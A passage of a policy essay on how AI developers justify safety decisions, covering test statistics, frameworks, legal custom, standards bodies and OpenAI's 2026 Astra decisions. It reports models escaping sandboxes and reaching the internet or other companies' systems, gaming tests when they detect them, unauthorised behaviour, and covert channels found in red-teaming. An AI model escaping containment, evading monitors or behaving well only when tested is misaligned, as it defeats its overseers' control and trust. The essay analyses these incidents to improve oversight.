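| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 73 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 7 |
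| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent (1 in 100,000) | Fewer than 1 |

So 300 clean trials, nearly a year of testing at one session a night, support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, even if the true rate is zero. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean trials. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 300 nights, and by then the company would probably want to use a newer model. Joshua Clymer raises the same problem, that some failures may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment.

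*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* distinguishes four claims that people might base on 10,000 clean tests of an AI agent: that testers saw no failure, that the agent passed the tests, that it will not fail in use, and that it cannot fail. The tests support a weaker version of the third claim, that the failure rate in use is below 0.03 per cent. No number of tests can show that failure is impossible. To show that, the developer needs a barrier, such as the lack of a network connection, and evidence that the barrier is sound.

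Even the weaker claim depends on the trials resembling real use. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find the flaw it used to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Half-hour trials would have missed the escape, however many the company ran. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so their clean records would have been misleading too. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Trials can also fail to be independent, because running a thousand copies of one model on the same task may give the developer little more information than running ten.

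A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. Suppose it behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it does so in 270 of 300 trials. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If it detects every test, the trials set no bound. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether a model in training recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. These sources show that informed people take the problem seriously, but they don't measure how often it happens. A developer should not put a 3/*n* figure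 for deliberate misbehaviour in a safety case until it can measure how often its own model games tests. The figure is safer for ordinary mistakes, which a model has no reason to hide.

### Do safety frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. Their essay appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that publishes views the institute as a whole may not share. They argue that a framework can fail in three ways: the company may not think of a danger, its tests may miss a dangerous ability, or its safeguards may not work. The remaining risk includes all three. None of the five companies estimated that total, said how much of it they would accept, or described a process for producing probabilities. Collman and colleagues think a company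 that goes ahead anyway is assuming that whatever its framework leaves out is small.

Collman and colleagues also find this confidence in the wording. Anthropic wrote that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, but the evidence supported only the claim that Anthropic believed this. In several frameworks, companies treated a model's test results as its actual abilities, although tests show only the minimum it can do. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, of how reliable their safeguards are and of how often tests miss a danger. They also want companies to publish how much remaining risk they would accept and explain how they reached each number.

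The best objection is probably that these numbers would be made up. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over months. A precise figure might then inspire more confidence than no figure, as Boeing's estimate for its batteries did. Collman and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a guess is still useful if the company states how uncertain the guess is.

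Their answer is mostly right. If a company's honest risk estimate ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, readers can see that the evidence doesn't justify a step that would be unacceptable at 1 in 100. But engineers can't tell from the range which safeguard to improve, so the numbers should supplement a safety case rather than replace it.

Companies have also changed their frameworks since the review. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers misalignment and links its capability levels to safety cases and to assessments of the risk remaining after safeguards. Some of the criticism is therefore out of date, but the complaint about unstated risk tolerances still applied in December 2025, when that score of 4 per cent appeared.

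Anthropic's chief executive offers a different defence, though not in answer to the MIRI essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and hold back their models, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that a careful company can push its competitors to improve. This is a good argument against treating a single estimate of total risk as fixed, but an outsider can't use it to judge how large the risk is now. Collman and colleagues knew of no published estimate showing that Anthropic's work reduces risk on balance. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A promise like this would be easier to check if the company stated in advance what evidence would change its mind.

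### Precaution or expected benefit?

A precautionary rule bars a step until the developer shows that the chance of severe harm is below a fixed limit. A rule that weighs expected benefits against expected harms allows the step if the benefits are greater. The two rules often lead to the same decision, but not always.

Suppose a developer has a model that speeds up drug research. The developer expects that releasing it to 2,000 laboratories would save 500 lives in the next year, but also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone would use it that year to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10 lives, so the weighing rule strongly favours release. If the precautionary limit for such an event is 1 in a million, however, the risk is ten times too high to allow release.

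Each rule has a serious weakness here. By the developer's own estimate, about 490 more people would die under the precautionary rule, which ignores deaths that result from waiting. The weighing rule depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The two sides balance if the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 2,000, because the expected loss from a million deaths is then 500 lives. If informed experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the expected loss ranges from 1,000 lives to a tenth of a life, and the weighing rule gives opposite answers at the two ends.

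One way to combine the rules is to count benefits only when the evidence rules out the break-even probability. Here the experts' range includes 1 in 2,000, so the developer should not release the model to all 2,000 laboratories. It could begin with 20 that it has vetted, which would bring some of the benefit while it gathers evidence. If the experts' range went no higher than 1 in 50,000, the developer could go ahead, though a strict precautionary rule would still forbid the release. This compromise applies to severe, irreversible harm. For smaller or reversible harms, ordinary weighing of benefits against harms is enough.

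No AI company or regulator has adopted this compromise, and people on different sides of the debate would object to it. Westover warns that a long pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first, and Amodei makes a similar point about authoritarian states. Collman and colleagues also accept weighing risks against benefits in principle, since they would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how large the risk is and who has to demonstrate it.

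Who receives the benefits also matters. Developers can reasonably weigh lives saved by new drugs against a risk to the public. They should give much less weight to faster research for the company that owns the overnight model, because the people exposed to the risk would get little in return.

### Is any of this binding?

None of these principles has enough agreement behind it to bind developers as IAS 8 binds companies to consult the Conceptual Framework. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. OpenAI expects its own guidelines to change. Amodei wants legislation that would include duties to assess risk, but that is still a proposal.

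There is some agreement on method. OpenAI and its critics at MIRI agree that clean test results do not show the limit of what a model can do. OpenAI's guidelines and Google DeepMind's framework both use safety cases, and even Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of development. A developer that treated clean test results as proof of safety, or never looked for evidence against its own argument, would struggle to defend its decision, although no regulator could penalise it for that alone. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

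California can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A large developer could therefore give a limit on risk legal force before the industry agrees on one by writing it into its framework, although the company would be choosing that limit itself.

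## How much weight should the practice of other AI companies carry?

A developer with no agreed limit on risk will look at what its competitors do. IAS 8 also lets accountants consider industry practice when no standard applies, but ranks it last. One reason is that an accounting treatment can become common even though the rules do not support it, as happened with cryptocurrency.

Accountants have a better reason than AI developers to follow common practice. Investors want to compare companies, so even a mediocre accounting treatment becomes more useful when every company adopts it. Safety gains much less from uniformity. If five developers use the same weak monitor, one trick may get past all five.

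Competitors' practice is better evidence of what is feasible than of what is safe. If a competitor has engineers approve every change its overnight model makes and still gets its research done, a developer can hardly claim that approval is unworkable. A competitor's decision to skip approval is much weaker evidence that approval is unnecessary, because the competitor may be saving money or may have been lucky so far. AI developers should therefore rank industry practice last among their sources of evidence, but give more weight to practice that is stricter than their own plan than to practice that is laxer.

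### What companies promise, do and know to work

Published policies are the easiest evidence to find. By December 2025, 20 companies had agreed to publish a policy on severe AI risks, and 12 had done so. METR counted how many of the 12 policies contained each of nine common elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
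| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Agreement is weakest on the commitments most likely to stop a project or produce bad news. The counts also don't reflect differences in wording. Amazon and OpenAI both count as having thresholds, but Amazon promised safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed one, whereas OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out. xAI's policy listed thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

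The policies offered little guidance on the overnight model. According to METR, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among the dangers they covered, though Microsoft and Magic covered some kinds of autonomy. Several companies have since revised their policies, and OpenAI's newer framework has tiers for loss of control. A developer that cites common practice should therefore give the date of its evidence.

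None of this shows what companies do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* comes closer, because it describes methods that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, use or are developing. To check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer may first compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, testers can check whether novices can use it to complete the laboratory steps that experts consider the main obstacle. If so, the testers can have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare success rates.

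Each stage of these tests takes more resources and provides stronger evidence than the last. Comparison with an earlier model provides the weakest evidence because it repeats any mistake in the earlier judgment. It can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that an ability such as operating a computer may need separate assessment even if the model does worse on traditional benchmarks.

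The report describes the field as a whole, so readers cannot tell which company runs which test. It also leaves out how to assess new safeguards and model alignment, and how to monitor a model after release. Companies have therefore converged more on how to test whether a model is dangerous than on what to do if it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an earlier paper in the series, acknowledged that there was little scientific consensus even on testing.

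Evidence that a practice works is even scarcer. Suppose ten companies each use a second model to monitor their research model, but none has planted sabotage to see whether the monitor catches it. The practice is common among them but untested. A developer should give more weight to one company that planted 200 flaws and published how many its monitor missed than to these ten.

The industry's practices may also be out of date, so a developer could follow all of them and still take too little care. In October 2026 AISI said that progress in AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models, especially now that risks appear during development.

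### What the law makes of an industry that lags

American courts faced this problem long before AI. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed the same practice as almost every other tug owner.

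In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though this was not yet standard practice in the industry. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. He concluded that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

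The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts apply the same idea to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats following industry custom as evidence that a defendant was careful and departing from it as evidence that it was not, though neither is conclusive.

Hand later suggested a test for precautions that does not rely on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to have engineers read every change the overnight model makes. If this lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and leaving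 it out looks negligent even if no competitor does it. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, the expected benefit is $500,000 and the developer could reasonably refuse. Hand's test is less strict than the British test of gross disproportion.

An AI developer will rarely know whether the right figure is one point or a tenth of a point. When nobody can estimate the probability, a jury may rely more heavily on what other companies did. This would help a developer that followed common practice, but plaintiffs could reply that the practice was new and unproven, that the industry had publicly warned of the danger, and that at least one competitor had shown a better safeguard was feasible. California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" does not make following them a defence.

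Custom also matters only to whether the developer took reasonable care. A plaintiff must first show that the developer owed a duty to the person harmed, which may be hard if a stranger misused the model. They must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and a court might instead blame a criminal who used the model. Negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. A plaintiff might also be able to sue under product liability law, but courts have not settled when an AI system counts as a product.

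Doctors get more protection from following custom, because many American courts judge them largely by the accepted practice of their profession. AI developers probably cannot count on the same treatment. Courts have generally declined to recognise a separate category of malpractice for computer professionals, and AI developers have no licensing body or settled professional standards.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes how uncertain the companies' own position is. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That suit alleges a violation of a computer-access statute, so it may offer little guidance on how a court would treat industry custom in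 a negligence case.

A company's own knowledge could matter more than its competitors' practices. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the breach. If a plaintiff proved something similar in a negligence case, evidence that other companies tested no better would probably not help the developer much.

### When a competitor's release can weaken a safeguard

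Some companies' safety frameworks explicitly take competitors' conduct into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

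Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in 2025. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only when it has a significant lead over competitors.

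A provision like this can lower standards across an industry even if no company makes a large change. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. Each allows itself to release a model whose filter misses dangerous requests up to 25% more often than the last comparable release's filter did, on the grounds that such a small change adds little risk.

| Release | Dangerous requests missed, per 10,000 |
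|---|---|
| Alder's first model | 100 |
| Birch's first model | 125 |
| Cedar's first model | 156 |
| Alder's second model | 195 |
| Birch's second model | 244 |
| Cedar's second model | 305 |

After two rounds the filters miss three times as many requests, although each company can truthfully say that it stayed close to the last release. If every company had to compare its model with Alder's first one, no model could miss more than 125 requests.

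OpenAI's version would prevent this slide, because Birch would have to remain stricter than Alder, but it would not necessarily prevent a slide towards the weakest company. Suppose all three filters miss 100 requests until Cedar releases a model whose filter misses 400. If Alder and Birch judged that attackers would use Cedar's model anyway, each could loosen its filter until it missed 390 and still be more protective than Cedar. If Cedar then repaired its filter, Alder and Birch would have the weakest filters, and Cedar could cite them the next time it wanted to loosen its own.

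The companies still have a reasonable case for such provisions. Safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter, blocking those questions may prevent very little harm. Customers may also move to a less careful company, giving it more money and influence. A rule that ignored these effects could weaken a careful developer without making the public safer.

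This argument works only for misuse, where an attacker can switch from one model to another. It fails for accidents and loss of control, because one company's carelessness does not make another's less dangerous. A developer therefore cannot justify dropping engineers' approval for its overnight model by pointing out that a competitor has done so.

Even for misuse, a second source of help may add more risk than the developer expects. Its model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at one difficult step, and an attacker may have more success with two models than with one. A developer that wants to keep such a provision could limit its effect with a few conditions:

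- It applies only to misuse, and only to the specific ability that the competitor has made available.
- The developer tests the competitor's system itself and does not rely on benchmark scores or press reports.
- It compares risk with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release.
- It sets a limit on total risk that no competitor's conduct can raise.
- It publishes its reasons before relaxing a safeguard, and restores the safeguard if the competitor's system becomes safer or disappears.

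Some companies already use fixed baselines elsewhere. In their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a baseline without generative AI, as METR records. Meta's thresholds instead depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its baseline rises as other companies' models improve.

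### The EU's version of the comparison

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also lets a developer rely on another model, but under stricter conditions. If a developer shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a given risk, it can skip some of the Code's requirements for that risk, including independent external evaluation.

The reference model must have reached the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full process for assessing and reducing risk, with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin, and must have no known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk.

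These conditions address most of the problem with Alder, Birch and Cedar. A competitor's release does not become a reference merely because it is on sale, unless it predates the chapter. The need for detailed knowledge also rules out most competitors' closed models, so a developer will usually have to compare its model with another of its own or with one whose weights are public. The wording also suggests that a model excused from part of the process does not count as having completed the full process. If so, companies cannot build a long chain in which each model relies on the one before.

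The test shares a weakness with the Forum's comparison of benchmark scores. A model can score no higher than its predecessor and still behave differently when it works alone for ten hours. For the overnight model, the developer should compare long autonomous sessions, and the systems the model can reach, with those of a reference model. If the developer has no reference model that worked under similar conditions, it should carry out the full assessment.

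### From practice to standards

In 2026 companies and governments began several efforts to formalize practice. The most ambitious industry plan would create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States set up a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

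*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They modelled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The lack of government oversight is a large departure from that model, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The new body would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out its enforcement powers.

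Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is legitimate. A testing rule written by the largest companies could be too expensive for smaller ones to follow, or so weak that the largest already comply. Stan notes that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

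The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In July it was negotiating standards for the release of advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call this document "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*.

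The six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept independent assessment, and have an independent board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

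Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. By contrast, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm.

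The Joint Commitment is a published promise by its six signatories, so under the AI hierarchy they should treat it as binding on the matters it covers. A signatory that ran the overnight model without monitoring its alignment would break that promise. But the terms are too broad to establish whether a particular monitor is good enough, and a company that did not sign can use them only as evidence of other companies' practice.

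Britain has more technical expertise but little more power. AISI has tested frontier models for three years and plans to work with developers and its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that it cannot compel companies to share their models and so relies on their goodwill. A developer should give AISI's advice more weight than a competitor's practices, since AISI has tested many companies' models and does not sell its own.

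In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among other things, it found that the rules lack a definition of acceptable risk, statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop a dangerous system. Companies could agree on a definition of acceptable risk, but their agreement could not give a public authority the power to inspect or halt a model.

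The Dumfries House Principles, which followed on 4 December, are more general. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The ten principles call for caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

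The Dumfries House Principles on AI are closer to a conceptual framework than to industry practice, because they set out values that companies have yet to turn into procedures. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the principles are meant to help people judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. A developer could cite the principle of human accountability to support keeping engineers in charge of its safety tests, but it could not use the principle of caution to work out how many failures to allow a monitor.

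OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company would slow down, and called for national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI that improves itself, Stan reports. Shared thresholds would help if they required every company to add safeguards at the same level of danger, because companies could then treat a competitor's weaker release as a breach rather than a reason to relax their own safeguards. But if each company could interpret the thresholds for itself, the problem with Alder, Birch and Cedar would largely remain.

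If the planned Standards Authority publishes rules, its members should follow them as their own commitments but should not cite them as independent proof that a safeguard is sufficient, just as a developer should not rewrite its framework to permit a step and then rely on the new text. The rules would deserve more weight if people outside the member companies could reject a draft, if the Authority published the evidence that each safeguard works, and if members could not weaken a rule just because one of them had stopped following it.

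## What have AI companies done when their own rules ran out?

Companies could not wait for a Standards Authority before deciding about models that their own rules did not fully cover. OpenAI made a series of such decisions in the second half of 2026, mostly about a model called Astra. Anthropic had faced a similar choice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Neither company could tell whether its model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, and each acted as if the model had. Anthropic had already written rules for a model above the threshold, but OpenAI had written little more than an instruction to stop.

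### What OpenAI's framework required at the top level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

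OpenAI's framework describes the controls that a High model needs and gives examples. For Critical cyber capability, its only instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written that standard. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one.

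The instruction to halt further development was strict, but it left a lot open. OpenAI itself would write the standard that ended the halt. The framework did not specify whether "further development" included safety training, testing or small experiments. It also did not make clear what to do with a model that might be Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who advise on these decisions, could find that a model had crossed a threshold, find that it had not, or ask for more testing. If a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding, but it did not promise to stop development.

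### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had already had one serious failure when it needed this rule. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

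Astra, a different model, had no part in that incident. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

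Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its framework required it to slow the release. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

OpenAI added on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also strengthened the isolation of its research systems. Engineers moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and many Astra workloads remained paused until they could be moved.

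Detectors now checked the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text the model produces) and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this took about 20 per cent of the computing power of the work it monitored. The company also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because the models it was now building required a broader approach.

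OpenAI stopped a good deal of work, but smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls, so it is unclear whether this amounted to the halt that the framework required. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not yet apply, because on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, or that the new security requirements were the missing standard. It made neither argument explicitly in its August posts. In August it attributed the two-week pause to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident, while in September it described the pause as a response to the incident. The break-in may have had more to do with the pause than the framework did.

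The uncertainty about Astra's abilities ended on 1 September, when OpenAI designated it Critical, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

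In the same post OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The main published results were:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59 per cent | 91.5 per cent |
| Attacked the surrounding systems when a task was extremely hard | 56 per cent of tests | No tests |

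These are large improvements, but neither result shows that the safeguards were good enough. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the harmful requests, which OpenAI's other filters and account checks would have to catch. OpenAI did not say how many tests produced the clean result in the second row. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and higher if Astra recognised some of the tests. OpenAI also did not publish a pass mark for either measure, so readers could see that Astra was safer than Sol but not how safe a Critical model had to be.

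At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. Astra was on the market by 11 September.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it designated Astra as Critical and approved it under the existing text, two weeks after announcing that the text needed revision. At least OpenAI did not rewrite the framework to permit the release. But it decided for itself which safeguards were enough to end the halt, because the framework gave nobody else that decision.

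### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September a model in training was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot service through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The system for stopping the run automatically then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported.

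OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second was right but did little good, because detecting an escape helps only if something then stops the model. In August OpenAI had also described network controls designed so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet, but in September the model reached it through one gap in a filter.

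OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It planned to resume after confirming the repair and having people try to break the system again. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident was narrower, applying mainly to reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

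Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI presented the pause as part of its normal way of working and expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Both readings are fair. A company should stop when its safety case fails, but two escapes in three months suggest that OpenAI restarted training on evidence that was too weak.

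On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Preparedness Framework has thresholds for capability, but the problem here was the model's behaviour. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but did not say in that statement where it was set.

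Outside experts welcomed the decision but did not want to depend on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called it great news but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared GPT-6.1 to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone debated the matter. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was less impressed. He said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and called for government-led regulation.

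OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity was another reason to be sceptical of the talk about slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that demand for Astra had left the company so short of capacity that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. Pausing a training run frees capacity. This doesn't show that OpenAI paused for commercial reasons, but an outsider would want to know whether the company discussed capacity when it decided to pause.

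### What OpenAI changed by November

In October, OpenAI described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it had rebuilt its training environment as an "offline world". It then had its strongest models attack the new barriers, which is the kind of test the laboratory analogy called for. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

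On 18 November OpenAI published an account of its safety practices for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and a separate mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

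The 35 seconds count from the order to stop, so how long the model runs also depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem. In September the model ran for about two and three-quarter hours after its escape. If detection again took 15 minutes and the new mechanism worked, the model would run for less than 16 minutes. A capable model could still do considerable harm in that time, so the lack of an internet connection matters more than the fast stop.

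The separate review before internal use is probably the most useful change for the overnight model in the opening example. In 2025, OpenAI's rules for models below the Critical level dealt mainly with release. A developer with a similar review would have to justify giving the overnight model access to working code, even if no customer would ever use the model.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic stated that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had this capability. The company could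 no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model.

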